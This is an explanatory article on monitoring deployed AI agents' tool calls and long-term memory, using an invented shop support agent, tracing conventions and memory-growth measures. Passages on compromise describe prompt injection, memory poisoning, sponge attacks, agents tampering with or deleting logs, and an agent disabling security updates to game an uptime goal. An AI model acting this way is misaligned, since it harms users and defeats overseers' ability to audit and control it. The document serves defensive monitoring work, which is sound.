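# Monitoring memory growth and anomalous tool use in deployed AI agents

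## What are an agent's memory and tool calls, and why watch them?

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can use outside functions and act on the results. A language model on its own only takes in and puts out text, so the software gives it functions to search a database, send an email or pay out money. A tool call is one request to such a function, and consists of the tool's name, its arguments (such as an order number) and the response. Many agents also have a long-term memory store, a database or set of files that keeps entries for later sessions. A session is one run of the agent on one task or conversation, from the first input to the last action.

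Operators have reason to watch both because an agent changes things outside itself through tool calls, and memory lets one session affect another. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, contrasts them with agents that reset. When an agent resets, a reviewer can judge each session alone and conclude that the agent behaved well if the prompt was clean and it had permission for its calls. This doesn't work for an agent that keeps a memory, because a record from months ago can shape or even authorize today's action. The survey's examples are ordinary products, such as a coding assistant that retains a project's conventions and a support agent that carries one case across many sessions.

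In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also advise operators to monitor an agent's tool calls and memory interactions along with its inputs and outputs, and to compare them with the agent's usual behaviour.

### An invented support agent

The sections that follow use one example deployment, and it is invented: no company runs it, and its figures come from no study. It is a customer-support agent for an online shop. It handles 2,000 sessions a day with about six tool calls in each, or some 12,000 calls a day. It has six tools:

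- search_help searches the shop's help articles.
- lookup_order fetches the details of an order.
- lookup_customer fetches a customer's record.
- issue_refund pays money back.
- send_email sends a message from the shop's address.
- write_memory adds an entry to the long-term memory store.

The search and lookup tools only read data. A refund or an email leaves the shop's systems, and the shop can't easily take it back. A call to write_memory changes nothing the customer sees, but it may change what the agent does next week.

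A memory write adds or changes an entry in the agent's memory store. The agent makes 1,000 memory writes a day, or one for every two sessions, and they account for about a twelfth of its tool calls. Entries expire after 30 days, so on a normal day 1,000 entries arrive, 1,000 expire, and the store holds about 30,000. All sessions share the store. The agent has no tool for reading it; the software searches it at the start of each session and adds the best matches to the model's input.

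The shop's engineers had to choose the expiry rule themselves. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured the running costs of ten ways of giving an agent memory, and none of the systems pruned or forgot entries by default.

### One session, step by step

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. The software assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the definitions of the six tools, any entries the memory search found, and the customer's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which outputs either a reply to the customer or a request for a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same choice between replying and calling a tool at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

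Here the model outputs a request to call lookup_order with the kettle's order number. The model can't run the function itself, so the software runs it, appends the request and the response to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model next requests search_help for the returns policy, then lookup_customer, issue_refund and send_email, in that order. The loop stops when the model outputs a message for the customer instead of another tool call.

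The model retains nothing from one pass to the next. Bolin explains that Codex resends the entire history with every request, so each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The total amount of text sent therefore rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the support agent's first prompt is 3,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes) and each tool call with its response adds 500. A session with six calls needs seven passes through the model and sends 31,500 tokens. A session with twelve calls sends 78,000, about two and a half times as many. This growth is normal and ends with the session.

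The sixth call in the kettle session, made before the closing message, is to write_memory with the text "Customer 4471 prefers refunds to replacements", which the software saves as an entry in the store. Agents write to memory in different ways. In some of the systems that Omri and colleagues tested, such as Mem0, the software calls a language model at fixed points to extract facts from the conversation, and compares each new fact with the existing ones to add, update or delete an entry. In others, such as Letta, memory operations are tools that the model may call. Someone who counts only tool calls may therefore miss memory writes in a system like Mem0.

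Three weeks later the same customer writes about a faulty toaster in a new session, so the prompt no longer contains the kettle conversation. The software's search finds the entry about refunds and inserts it, and the model calls issue_refund without offering a replacement, although nobody in this session has mentioned a refund. An engineer who reads only this session's trace (the ordered record of its model calls, tool calls, memory reads and memory writes) will find the entry that prompted the refund, but will have to look at the kettle session from three weeks earlier to learn how it got there. Ding and colleagues warn of this effect, in which a stored preference silently fixes the default arguments of a tool call.

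### Three tiers of memory, and the computer's own

In this example, "memory" refers to several things that grow for different reasons. One is the context window, the text the model can read at one step, measured in tokens. Every model has a maximum, which in Bolin's account includes both input and output, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls in one turn can exhaust it. To prevent this, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once the token count passes a set threshold.

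Session state is data that the software keeps for the current session and need not show to the model. Examples in Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit (ADK) include the items in a shopping cart and the preferences a user has mentioned in that conversation. The support agent's software might record that the customer has proved her identity. Google Cloud likewise distinguishes state, which is temporary and belongs to one conversation, from memory, which an agent can use across many.

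The long-term memory store is the only one of the three tiers meant to outlast the session. A larger context window can't replace it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a larger window improves recall within a session but doesn't by itself carry anything over to the next one. Another survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), adds that a long window provides no way to delete an entry or control who may see it.

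All of these are separate from the computer's RAM, which holds its running programs. Engineers have monitored RAM for decades, and most of them take "memory growth" to mean a program using more and more of it. But RAM use is a poor guide to what an agent has stored. Omri and colleagues gave the systems one user's history of about a million tokens, and the largest resulting store took up about 62 megabytes on disk; Mem0's took about 12. The graphics processor that ran their models had 80 gigabytes of memory, three quarters of it set aside for the language model. A store could double in size or fill with useless entries without a noticeable change in memory use on that scale. A leak in the shop's web server would increase RAM use without changing the agent's entries.

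*AGENTREL08-BP04 Track agent memory utilization metrics*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists monitoring only the infrastructure's memory as a common mistake. An agent whose context has filled up looks healthy from outside but lacks the information to do its work. AWS also gives a separate remedy for each memory tier, which is a practical reason to distinguish the tiers.

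| Kind of memory | What it holds in the support agent | When it goes | Remedy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Instructions, messages, tool responses, retrieved entries | At the end of the session, or at compaction | Summarise the context |
| Session state | The mark that the customer has proved her identity | At the end of the session | Prune session data |
| Long-term memory store | About 30,000 entries | After 30 days, by the shop's own rule | Consolidate entries |
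| RAM | The running programs and their working data | When the program stops | Fix the leak or add capacity |

### Compromise and malfunction

These records can be disturbed by a malfunction or a compromise. A malfunction is caused by a bug, a loop, or a bad memory policy, meaning poor rules for what to store and for how long. In a compromise, an outsider steers the agent. An outsider is anyone without the authority to give the instruction, and can be a customer or even an employee. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an employee outside the IT group asks an agent that installs software patches to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

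Prompt injection, the best-known way to compromise an agent, is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. A language model receives the shop's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same prompt, and may act on either. The directorate gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In memory poisoning, the attacker plants entries in the memory store to steer the agent later. Lin and colleagues trace one such attack, in which an agent summarises a doctored web page into a memory entry during routine browsing. In a session days or weeks later, the software retrieves the entry, which alters the agent's tool calls. A detector that examines one exchange at a time can't connect the two events.

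An agent can behave just as strangely when nobody is attacking it. When Omri and colleagues ran Letta with models on their own hardware, they had to cap repeated tool calls because the models otherwise emitted hundreds of duplicate memory calls. AWS describes how an agent can store a fact that the model made up, which a later session then retrieves as context and uses as the basis for an answer. Lin and colleagues note a subtler error, in which a summary turns a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. An agent may also reach its goal by a shortcut that nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. In the directorate's example, an agent tasked with maximising uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots.

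To notice any of this, an operator needs a baseline, a statistical description of the agent's normal behaviour to compare new behaviour with. It has to be statistical because, as the directorate observes, an agent's actions can differ even when the prompts are identical. This is partly because there is chance in how a model produces its output. For the support agent, a baseline might record that sessions average six tool calls and how widely they vary around that number. The same baseline would be useless for a different agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests measuring outgoing email volume and retrievals across customers for a support agent, and commit rates and commands executed for a coding agent.

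An anomaly is a departure from the baseline, whatever its cause. It does not prove that something is wrong with the agent, since a faulty batch of kettles would send refunds far above normal even if the agent did its job perfectly. An agent can also be misused without producing an anomaly. An attacker who works through a trusted agent uses the agent's own identity and permissions, and the directorate warns that the resulting audit logs can look legitimate.

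Compromise and malfunction can leave the same trace, because both act through the same loop and the same tools. The directorate describes a small flaw in how several agents hand work to one another, which makes them replan repeatedly and drives up tool calls until the system strains. It also describes sponge attacks, in which someone deliberately makes a system use up computing power, memory or calls to outside services. The two could look identical on a chart of calls per minute. Malfunction and compromise can also occur in the same incident. In the directorate's scenario, the strained agents then select a malicious outside tool, which injects its own instructions.

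AWS treats much the same signals as both a cost problem and a possible security problem. In *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, it treats bursts of tool calls and memory growth as expensive faults and sends the alerts to the developers who own the agent. Its security guidance treats call rates and resource use as possible signs that the agent is misbehaving, and responds by cutting off the agent's credentials. Both readings are reasonable, so an operator who sees a single spike still has to choose between them.

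Suppose one session of the support agent contains forty calls to lookup_customer. The customer database may have been timing out, with the model repeating the same request after every error. Or the customer may have pasted in a message containing an instruction to fetch other people's records. The tool name and the number of calls are the same in both cases, but the arguments help distinguish them, since a retry loop repeats one customer number and a theft would need forty different ones. However, a bug that put order numbers in the customer number field would also produce forty different values.

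With memory, an attack and an innocent mistake can look even more alike. A shop's agent might have a memory entry that reads "refund orders under £50 without looking them up", followed by a week of issue_refund calls with no lookup_order before them. An outsider may have planted the entry through an email. Or a staff member may have waived the check once, for one customer, and the model's summary turned the exception into a rule. The entry and the refunds would be identical in both cases. To tell which happened, the shop needs the entry's provenance, the record of where it came from, and it has that only if its software saved it when the entry was written.

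## What does an operator need to record?

To investigate a session after it has ended, an operator needs a record of each step the agent took. The operator must also be able to follow a memory entry from the session that wrote it to the sessions that used it. Engineers already record the steps of ordinary web services with a technique called tracing. Tracing records each operation, such as a database query, as a span. A span has a name, a start and end time, named values called attributes, and usually the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. The parent links connect the spans into a tree, called a trace.

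OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides software and a common format for producing traces. It also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for spans and attributes, so a chart built for one company's agent can work for another's.

### How OpenTelemetry represents a session

In the conventions for generative AI, an invoke_agent span covers one run of the agent, a chat span covers one pass through the model, and an execute_tool span covers one tool call. Memory operations have spans of their own. The session about the broken kettle would produce this tree:

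```
invoke_agent support-agent
    search_memory
    chat
    execute_tool lookup_order
    chat
    execute_tool search_help
    chat
    execute_tool lookup_customer
    chat
    execute_tool issue_refund
    chat
    execute_tool send_email
    chat
    execute_tool write_memory
        create_memory
    chat
```

That makes 16 spans. The shop's 2,000 sessions a day would produce slightly fewer than 32,000 spans, because only about half the sessions write to memory. Each memory write appears twice, as a tool call and as a memory operation, so an engineer who added the two together would report 2,000 writes a day instead of 1,000. In a system like Mem0, where the software writes to memory without a tool call, only the memory span would exist.

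The customer may send several messages in one session, and the software may start a new trace for each. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* therefore gives the invoke_agent span a conversation identifier, which lets the operator link the session's traces.

None of these names is final. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the generative AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026. The new repository marks them as "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every version of the main conventions from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the attribute gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. A detector that searches for the old name finds nothing after such an upgrade, and its operator may mistake the missing results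 for a lack of activity. The name of one token count also differs within the project's own materials. It contains "cache_creation" in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the old registry of attribute names, but "cache_write" in version 1.3b0 of the project's Python package, described by OpenTelemetry (2026).

*OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), a post on the developer site DEV Community, still advises companies to build on the standard rather than on one vendor's format, because two well-known vendors of monitoring software, Langfuse and Galileo, were taken over or had takeovers planned within four months. According to the post, the names change mostly in peripheral areas such as graphs of cooperating agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Operators of agents work largely in those areas, so the changes still affect them.

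Memory operations are among the newest additions to the conventions. The old registry lists nine kinds of operation, none of which concerns memory. According to Wang, the current conventions do define memory operations, but a span appears only if the agent's framework, or code the operator adds, produces it.

### The record of a tool call

The standard attributes cover only part of what an investigator would want to know about a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires an execute_tool span to contain the type of operation and, if the call failed, the class of error. It also recommends recording the tool's name. The arguments and the response are opt-in, so the software leaves them out unless the operator asks for them. The agent's name and version belong to the invoke_agent span above it. The execute_tool span has no standard attribute for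 the user or the permission decision, so the operator would have to add both.

Here is a full record of the refund in the kettle session, with the question that each field answers.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | support-agent, version 14 | Which agent made the call, and in which configuration? |
| Session | S-20817, fourth tool call | What happened before and after it? |
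| User | Customer 4471, identity proved | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Tool | issue_refund | What kind of action was it? |
| Arguments | Order 88213, £34 | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Response | Accepted, payment reference R-5520 | Did the action take effect? |
| Permission decision | Allowed at 14:02:11 under the £100 refund rule | Who or what authorised it, and when? |
| Time | 14:02:11, lasting 0.4 seconds | When did it happen, and how long did it take? |

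The version matters because an agent's behaviour can change without an attack or a fault. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends that operators be able to trace a change in behaviour to a new configuration, a new model or a shift in the inputs. If refunds doubled on the day the shop switched models, the version field would help the operator connect the increase to the switch. AWS also includes escalation and task completion rates in an agent's baseline. These rates describe whole sessions, so the shop needs one more field on the invoke_agent span to record how the session ended.

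The permission decision needs its own timestamp because software sometimes makes the decision once and reuses it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that sorts support tickets and relies on decisions cached at start-up. After an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent can call account-management functions that should require a fresh check for each request. In a log that recorded only "allowed", those calls would look the same as properly authorised ones. The log should also include refusals. An agent's failed attempt to refund £5,000 changes nothing, but it is evidence, and the directorate advises operators to prioritise reviewing cases in which a guardrail was triggered or a person denied an action.

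Even the minimal record can separate some faults from attacks. The session with forty calls to lookup_customer could have been a retry loop or a theft. If the customer database was timing out, the failed calls would have a timeout in the error field, whereas a successful theft would produce forty calls without errors. The shop could tell the two apart without storing any customer numbers. It would still need the arguments to recognise a bug that makes forty successful requests for the same customer.

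### The record of a memory write

The shop's record of a memory write has to remain useful for longer, since the entry may affect a session weeks later. This is the record for the entry from the kettle session:

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | M-51907, "Customer 4471 prefers refunds to replacements" | What did the agent store? |
| Size | 45 characters | How much did the write add to the store? |
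| Session | S-20817 | Which trace shows how the entry came about? |
| Source | The customer's first message | Whose words does the entry rest on? |
| Trust level | Customer, identity proved | How much authority should the entry have? |
| Parent entries | None | Did the software build it from older entries? |
| Later retrievals | One, in the toaster session three weeks later | Which sessions may it have influenced? |

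Latitude sells monitoring for agents, and its documentation, *Memory*, shows how much of this the OpenTelemetry spans can supply. It lists seven operations, which create, update, delete or search entries and create or delete whole stores. The spans' attributes identify the store and the entry, count the entries affected, and can include the search query and the entry's text. Latitude saves each write as a new version and links it to its session and user. It also logs each retrieval with the query that found the entry.

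An operator can't match a search result to its entry if the result lacks an entry identifier, so the list of later retrievals will have gaps. Latitude treats a delete_memory span without an entry identifier as wiping the entire store.

An operator should record an entry's size in a separate field. Latitude calculates the number of tokens from the text, so an operator who doesn't send the text doesn't get a token count. The shop's software could instead measure the entry when writing it and record only the size, which is enough to track growth.

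The listed attributes don't include a trust level or parent entries, though the shop would want both when investigating an entry such as the one that waived the order check for refunds under £50. The source and session identifier would let an engineer open the right trace and see whether the entry came from an outsider or a member of staff.

The software has to fill in the source field, because if the model supplies it as an argument to write_memory, an injected instruction can make the model write "staff". The software can't determine which part of the prompt the model drew on, but it has the whole prompt. A cautious rule would be to list everything in the prompt as a possible source and give the entry the trust level of the least trusted item. Many harmless entries would then get a low trust level, since most support sessions contain text from outside.

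When the software merges memory entries, the operator needs to record which entries the new one came from (its parent entries). Suppose the software merges ten entries into one and deletes the originals, and one of the ten came from a stranger's email. The stranger's claim is now in an entry with a new identifier and a recent date. Unless the record lists the ten parents, an investigator can't trace the claim back to the email.

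### Where to collect the records

The shop can collect these records in three places. The usual one is the agent's own software, which runs the loop and produces the spans above. The second is a gateway, a separate program that every tool call must pass through to reach the tool. The third is the operating system and the network, which can log what the agent's computer does regardless of what the agent's software reports.

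| Collection point | What it sees | What it misses | Could a compromised agent alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | Prompts, model outputs, tool calls, memory reads and writes | What a tool does after it receives the call | Yes, if a tool can reach the log or an attacker can run code in the software |
| Gateway | Tool names, arguments, responses, permission decisions | Prompts, and any call that goes around it | Not the stored record, but it could send the gateway false details |
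| Operating system and network | Programs started, files opened, connections made, amounts of data sent | The customer and the purpose, and usually the content of encrypted traffic | Only with control of the computer, and network logs kept elsewhere stay out of reach |

How easily an attacker can tamper with the first kind of record depends on what they have compromised. An outsider who uses prompt injection controls only what the model outputs. None of the support agent's six tools can access a log, so the injected text can't make the agent erase any records. A coding agent that can run commands is more exposed, because injected text can make it delete the log files if its account has permission. An attacker who runs code inside the agent's software can send false spans or stop the software from sending any.

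A gateway is the natural place to record permission decisions, since it can also make them. This works only if the agent has no other route to the tools. If the agent's software holds the password for the payment service, it can call the service directly, and the gateway won't record the call. The gateway also depends on the agent's software for some facts. It can log that the agent made a request on behalf of customer 4471, but verifying that she was present requires separate proof, such as her login token.

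Operating system and network records contain little information about a refund. They are more useful for agents that run programs, because a script can connect to an unknown server without making a tool call. The directorate notes that tools may act outside the monitoring boundary, which limits all three collection points. If the shop used another company's translation tool, it would see the text go out and the translation come back, but it wouldn't see the tool's server pass a copy to someone else.

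Commercial detectors often rely on records from the agent's own software. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that reads an agent's OpenTelemetry logs and traces after the event, which avoids slowing the agent down. Google Cloud contrasts it with tools that inspect traffic at the edge of a network, which have far less context. But the service's evidence is limited to what the agent's software reported, so it can't examine an agent that sends no telemetry.

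### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend broad monitoring that includes user prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. They also recommend logging changes to an agent's identity and privileges, recording what information the agent retrieved, and keeping tool logs readable by people. The spans can't satisfy the whole list because, as Wang notes, they don't expose a model's private reasoning. The agencies give no measurements of how much each practice helps, so their recommendations are expert judgement.

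Two of the recommendations are meant to protect the logs. Agents should run in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and any request to delete logs should be quarantined until a person approves it. The quarantine would have stopped the patching agent from deleting the firewall logs at an employee's request.

An agent's own software can't literally have "no write access" if it produces spans, because it has to send those records somewhere. Operators usually handle this with a separate collector that accepts new records but doesn't let the software change or delete old ones. An attacker who later takes over the software can then send false records or stop sending them, but can't rewrite what it sent before. If the software numbers the records in each session, missing records show up as gaps in the numbering.

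The agencies also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against system logs. The shop's simplest check is to compare the number of tool calls in the traces with the number the gateway recorded. If one day's traces contain 12,000 calls and the gateway recorded 12,040, forty calls reached the tools without appearing in a trace. The agent's software may have crashed before it sent its last spans, or someone may have stolen its credentials and used them from another computer. The gateway's entries show which tools the forty calls reached, and the payment company's statement shows whether any money moved.

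The comparison only works if the monitors can fail separately. A gateway that runs under the same account as the agent and writes to the same log adds little. The traces must also be complete. Many companies save money by sampling, or keeping only some of their traces. A shop that kept one trace in ten would expect its totals to disagree, and would have a nine in ten chance of discarding the trace of any particular theft.

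### Volume and privacy

The directorate asks operators to record everything, but it also warns that long reasoning chains and large contexts produce very large logs. Much of what they contain is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight, which makes useful signals harder to find. The directorate recommends storage-efficient logging that doesn't lose critical information, but doesn't specify a method.

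Much of the repetition comes from saving every prompt in full, because each one contains the whole conversation so far. Of the 31,500 tokens in a session with six tool calls, only 6,000 are distinct. If all the shop's sessions were like that, full prompts would come to 63 million tokens a day. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 250 megabytes, which a small company can easily store. But with the same prompt sizes, a coding agent that makes 200 tool calls in a session sends about 10.7 million tokens, about 100 times the 103,000 distinct ones.

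The software can avoid most of this by saving only the new text at each step, and an investigator can rebuild any prompt from the pieces. After compaction, the earlier pieces no longer reproduce the prompt, so the software has to save the shortened history as new text. Truncating long messages, which OpenTelemetry allows, is riskier because an attacker's instruction may be near the end of a long document.

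Privacy is the harder problem, because a support agent's prompts contain names, addresses and complaints, and a complete log is a second copy of them all. OpenTelemetry therefore tells software makers not to capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default. It says operators who need them can put the content directly on the spans, which suits test systems or companies whose trace storage meets the privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span. Engineers could then see that a refund took 0.4 seconds, but only an investigator with separate permission could read the customer's message.

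With the default settings, the shop would know that its agent called issue_refund at 14:02, but not for which order or for how much. Some detectors can't run on such records. Google Cloud's service, for example, requires the operator to capture prompts and responses. Operators can also record partial information to answer particular questions. For example, the software could replace each customer number with a code calculated using a secret key, so that an engineer could tell a retry loop from a possible theft without learning who the customers were.

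Memory logs also make deletion harder. The shop's entries expire after 30 days, but a ledger that keeps the full text of every version, as Latitude's does, may still have the text afterwards. If a customer asked the shop to erase her data, the shop would have to remove it from the log as well as from the agent's store, which it couldn't do if the log can't be changed. Storing the text separately from the log eases this conflict, because the shop can delete the text and still keep a record that entry M-51907 existed, who wrote it and which sessions retrieved it.

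Storing metadata and text separately also lets an operator keep them for different periods. An entry can influence a session up to 30 days after the agent wrote it, so a shop that discarded all its records after two weeks would have lost those of the kettle session before the toaster session took place. It could keep the metadata for a year and the text for 60 days. Wang advises companies to write a policy on such matters before they turn on content capture, including what to filter, where the data may go and who may retrieve it.

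## How is memory growth measured?

Records of model calls and memory writes contain token counts, sizes and times, which an operator can add up to track how an agent's memory grows. Each tier of memory needs its own measures.

### The context window

The simplest measure is utilisation, the number of tokens in the prompt as a share of the model's maximum. The support agent's prompt reaches 6,000 tokens by the end of a session with six tool calls, or 3% of a 200,000-token window. AWS recommends counting the system prompt, retrieved context, conversation history and tool results separately, to show which of them is filling the window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points to another component, the tool definitions, which the software sends with every request. If a shop gave its agent fifty more tools, their definitions would take up part of the window before the customer's first message.

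Tool results are usually the first place to look for memory growth. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined real users' sessions with systems such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found that tool results took up the largest share of the context and kept growing as the agent worked.

AWS suggests an alarm at 80% utilisation, which should trigger summarising or pruning. In a 200,000-token window that is 160,000 tokens, and the support agent would need 314 tool calls in one session to reach it. This may be too late for some models, because a model's reasoning gets worse as its context grows, and according to *Context Compaction Theory* the length at which this starts to matter is often much smaller than the hard limit. If a model's work deteriorated from 100,000 tokens onwards, the alarm would sound 60,000 tokens late.

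Utilisation also falls after every compaction, so a session that has filled its window five times can end with the same reading as a short one. An operator should therefore also count compactions per session.

### Session state

The natural measure of session state is bytes per session. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured everything an agent's run leaves on disk, including logs and saved state. They built the same agent in eight frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and had it answer questions about 600 kilobytes of documents. The LangGraph version left 5.1 megabytes per task and the CrewAI version left 0.32, although both answered every question correctly. Part of the extra data is useful, since CrewAI's files weren't enough to reconstruct the conversation. But the OpenAI Agents SDK version left only 0.33 megabytes, and its files were enough. The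 number of bytes depends heavily on the framework, so an operator learns more by comparing an agent with its own past than with someone else's agent.

Yu and colleagues also measured how the bytes grow as a session gets longer. Their agents reread a two-kilobyte status file for 25, 50, 100 or 200 rounds, and they fitted the formula

S ∝ T^α

where S is the number of bytes left, T is the number of rounds, and α is the growth exponent. With an exponent of 1, twice as many rounds leave twice as many bytes, and with an exponent of 2 they leave four times as many. Frameworks that saved the full history at every step had exponents of up to 1.95, and one run of 200 rounds left 323 megabytes. Frameworks that limited the history stayed close to 1. An operator who knows the exponent can tell whether a very large session is a fault or just a long session in a framework that saves everything repeatedly.

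### The long-term store

The size of the long-term store can be measured in entries or bytes, and the two measures can diverge. The entry about customer 4471 is 45 characters long, or about 45 bytes. The software also stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that it can search by meaning. A common length is 1,536 numbers, which take up about six kilobytes. At that length, the support agent's 30,000 entries would need about 184 megabytes for embeddings and under two megabytes for text.

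Deleting an entry doesn't always free its bytes. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains that deleted rows can stay in a database's free pages, and deleted embeddings can stay in the index files. Version 2.2.1 of Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. If the number of entries is steady while the bytes keep rising, possible causes include this leftover data and longer entries.

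The write rate measures how fast the store takes in new material. It is more informative per session than per day, because a busy day raises the daily figure even if the agent behaves as usual. In a test on long conversations, *Forget the Lineage* recorded 967 entries from 2,795 messages, or about one for every three. A falling rate can also be a sign of a fault. When *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) joined short sessions into longer ones, Mem0 and another system, MemU, wrote fewer and less informative entries and lost details needed to answer later questions.

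The deletion rate shows whether entries are being removed, and in some systems almost none are. The version of Mem0 that Omri and colleagues tested could delete facts, but Mem0's documentation describes an extraction step that only adds them. In a store with a maximum size, the write and deletion rates may be the only signs of change. *AtomMem* (2026) limited a store to 20 entries and retrained the agent with a prompt that encouraged it to delete. The agent then created fewer entries and made more updates and deletions, but a chart of the number of entries would have stayed flat at 20.

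Duplicates make a store larger without adding information. An operator can find exact copies by comparing the text, but finding near-copies, such as "prefers refunds" and "would rather have her money back", requires comparing embeddings and choosing how similar two entries must be to count as duplicates. Comparing raw files doesn't work well. Yu and colleagues found almost no repetition in LangGraph's raw files because the database had split long texts across pages, so the copies no longer lined up. In the database's actual contents, each piece of text appeared 12 times on average.

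Duplicates can keep an agent from seeing entries it needs, because the software retrieves only a few at a time. In an experiment in *Memory in the Loop* (2026), surplus entries brought a store to 12 items, but the software read only eight, and the four it left out included a constraint the agent needed. A check that refused duplicates repaired the store, but the model kept making the duplicate calls. An operator who uses such a check should therefore count attempted writes as well as stored entries, because the stored count won't show the repeated calls.

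A memory store can have few duplicates and still contain false entries. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested Mem0's deduplication with several models. Deduplication absorbed 67% of the entries admitted with Gemma and 86% with Llama, mostly by merging false claims into false beliefs already in the store.

Entry age is the best check on an expiry rule. If the support agent's expiry works, its entries have an average age of about 15 days, and none is older than 30. A single 31-day-old entry proves that the rule has failed, without any statistical test. Age also matters for privacy, since Lin and colleagues warn that sensitive content can accumulate indefinitely in a store without automatic expiry. The software must keep each entry's original date when it updates or merges entries, or old material will look new.

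The last measure is the share of entries that the software has ever retrieved. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a simple conversational agent that held 675 entries and retrieved five at a time. As such a store grows, each entry has a smaller chance of reaching the model. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the share in stores that agents built while working through long series of tasks. In programming tasks, the stores held 161 to 296 entries, and agents received over 90% of them at least once. In a set of trivia questions, the stores held 1,367 to 4,960 entries, and the share was between 40% and 63%. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that size caused the lower share. For the support agent, the fairest version would be the share of expiring entries that no session ever retrieved, because an entry written yesterday has had little time to be retrieved.

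Counting retrieved entries still overstates how many are useful. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, had a language model judge what happened to each retrieved entry in 8,000 runs of coding agents. Most entries were irrelevant to the task, and the agents made no use of 51% to 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the memory system. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) examined retrieval logs from fourteen benchmarks and concluded that they couldn't establish the value of any single entry. An operator can use the share to find entries that could be deleted without loss, but not to show that the others helped.

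### The balance of writes and deletions

The number of entries, the write rate and the deletion rate are linked by simple bookkeeping:

N(t+1) = N(t) + W(t) − D(t)

N(t) is the number of entries at the start of day t, W(t) is the number the agent adds that day, and D(t) is the number the software deletes that day. An update changes an entry without adding one, so it doesn't count towards W. Merging ten entries into one counts as one addition and ten deletions.

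If every entry expires after L days, the entries that the software deletes today are the ones that the agent added L days ago. The store then holds exactly the last L days of additions. With an average of w additions a day, its steady size is

N = w × L

For the support agent, the steady size is 1,000 × 30, or 30,000 entries. Without expiry or any other deletion, the store grows by w entries a day for as long as the agent runs.

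The equation also shows why an operator needs to record writes and deletions separately. Suppose a sale doubles the shop's traffic and the agent adds 2,000 entries a day. The store grows by 1,000 a day for 30 days and then levels off at 60,000. If instead the traffic stays normal and the expiry stops, the store also grows by 1,000 a day. The store's size would be the same in both cases for a month, but the write count would double in the first and the deletion count would drop to zero in the second.

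Some memory services don't supply both counts. According to AWS's *AgentCore generate memory observability data*, the default metrics of Amazon's managed memory service include a count of created items, which combines raw conversation events with long-term entries, but not the number of deletions or the size of the store. An operator can get the size by listing the long-term entries every night. If the shop knows tonight's size, last night's size and the number of additions, it can use the equation to calculate the number of deletions. Companies that do none of this are at the lowest level of AWS's maturity scale, where they discover growth only through a bill or an overflowing context window.

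### What "2x per hour" means

AWS also publishes a threshold for the long-term store, "Memory storage growth at 2x per hour", in a list of "reasonable initial thresholds". AWS doesn't define it further, so it could mean that the store doubles within an hour or that it grows at twice its normal hourly rate.

On the first reading, the alarm goes off only when the support agent adds 30,000 entries in one hour, or about 360 from every session. Only something like a runaway loop or a bulk import could add that many. On the second reading, it goes off at 84 new entries an hour, since the agent normally adds about 42. An operator who copies the rule into a monitoring system has to decide which reading to program.

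This threshold and the 80% alarm are rules of thumb from AWS, which doesn't present either as an experimental result. Nothing suggests that 80% works better than 70%, or that 2x works better than 3x.

### A failed expiry job

Suppose the shop deletes expired entries with a nightly job, and a software update breaks that job. The agent still adds 1,000 entries a day, but nothing removes the old ones. After 30 days the store has doubled to 60,000 entries.

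A threshold of "2x per hour" doesn't catch this fault promptly, whether it means doubling in an hour or growing at twice the normal rate. The store grows by 42 entries an hour, or 0.14%. This is also its normal daytime rate, because the fault only stops the store from shrinking at night. If the software deleted entries continuously instead, normal net growth would be close to zero, and "twice the normal rate" would be meaningless.

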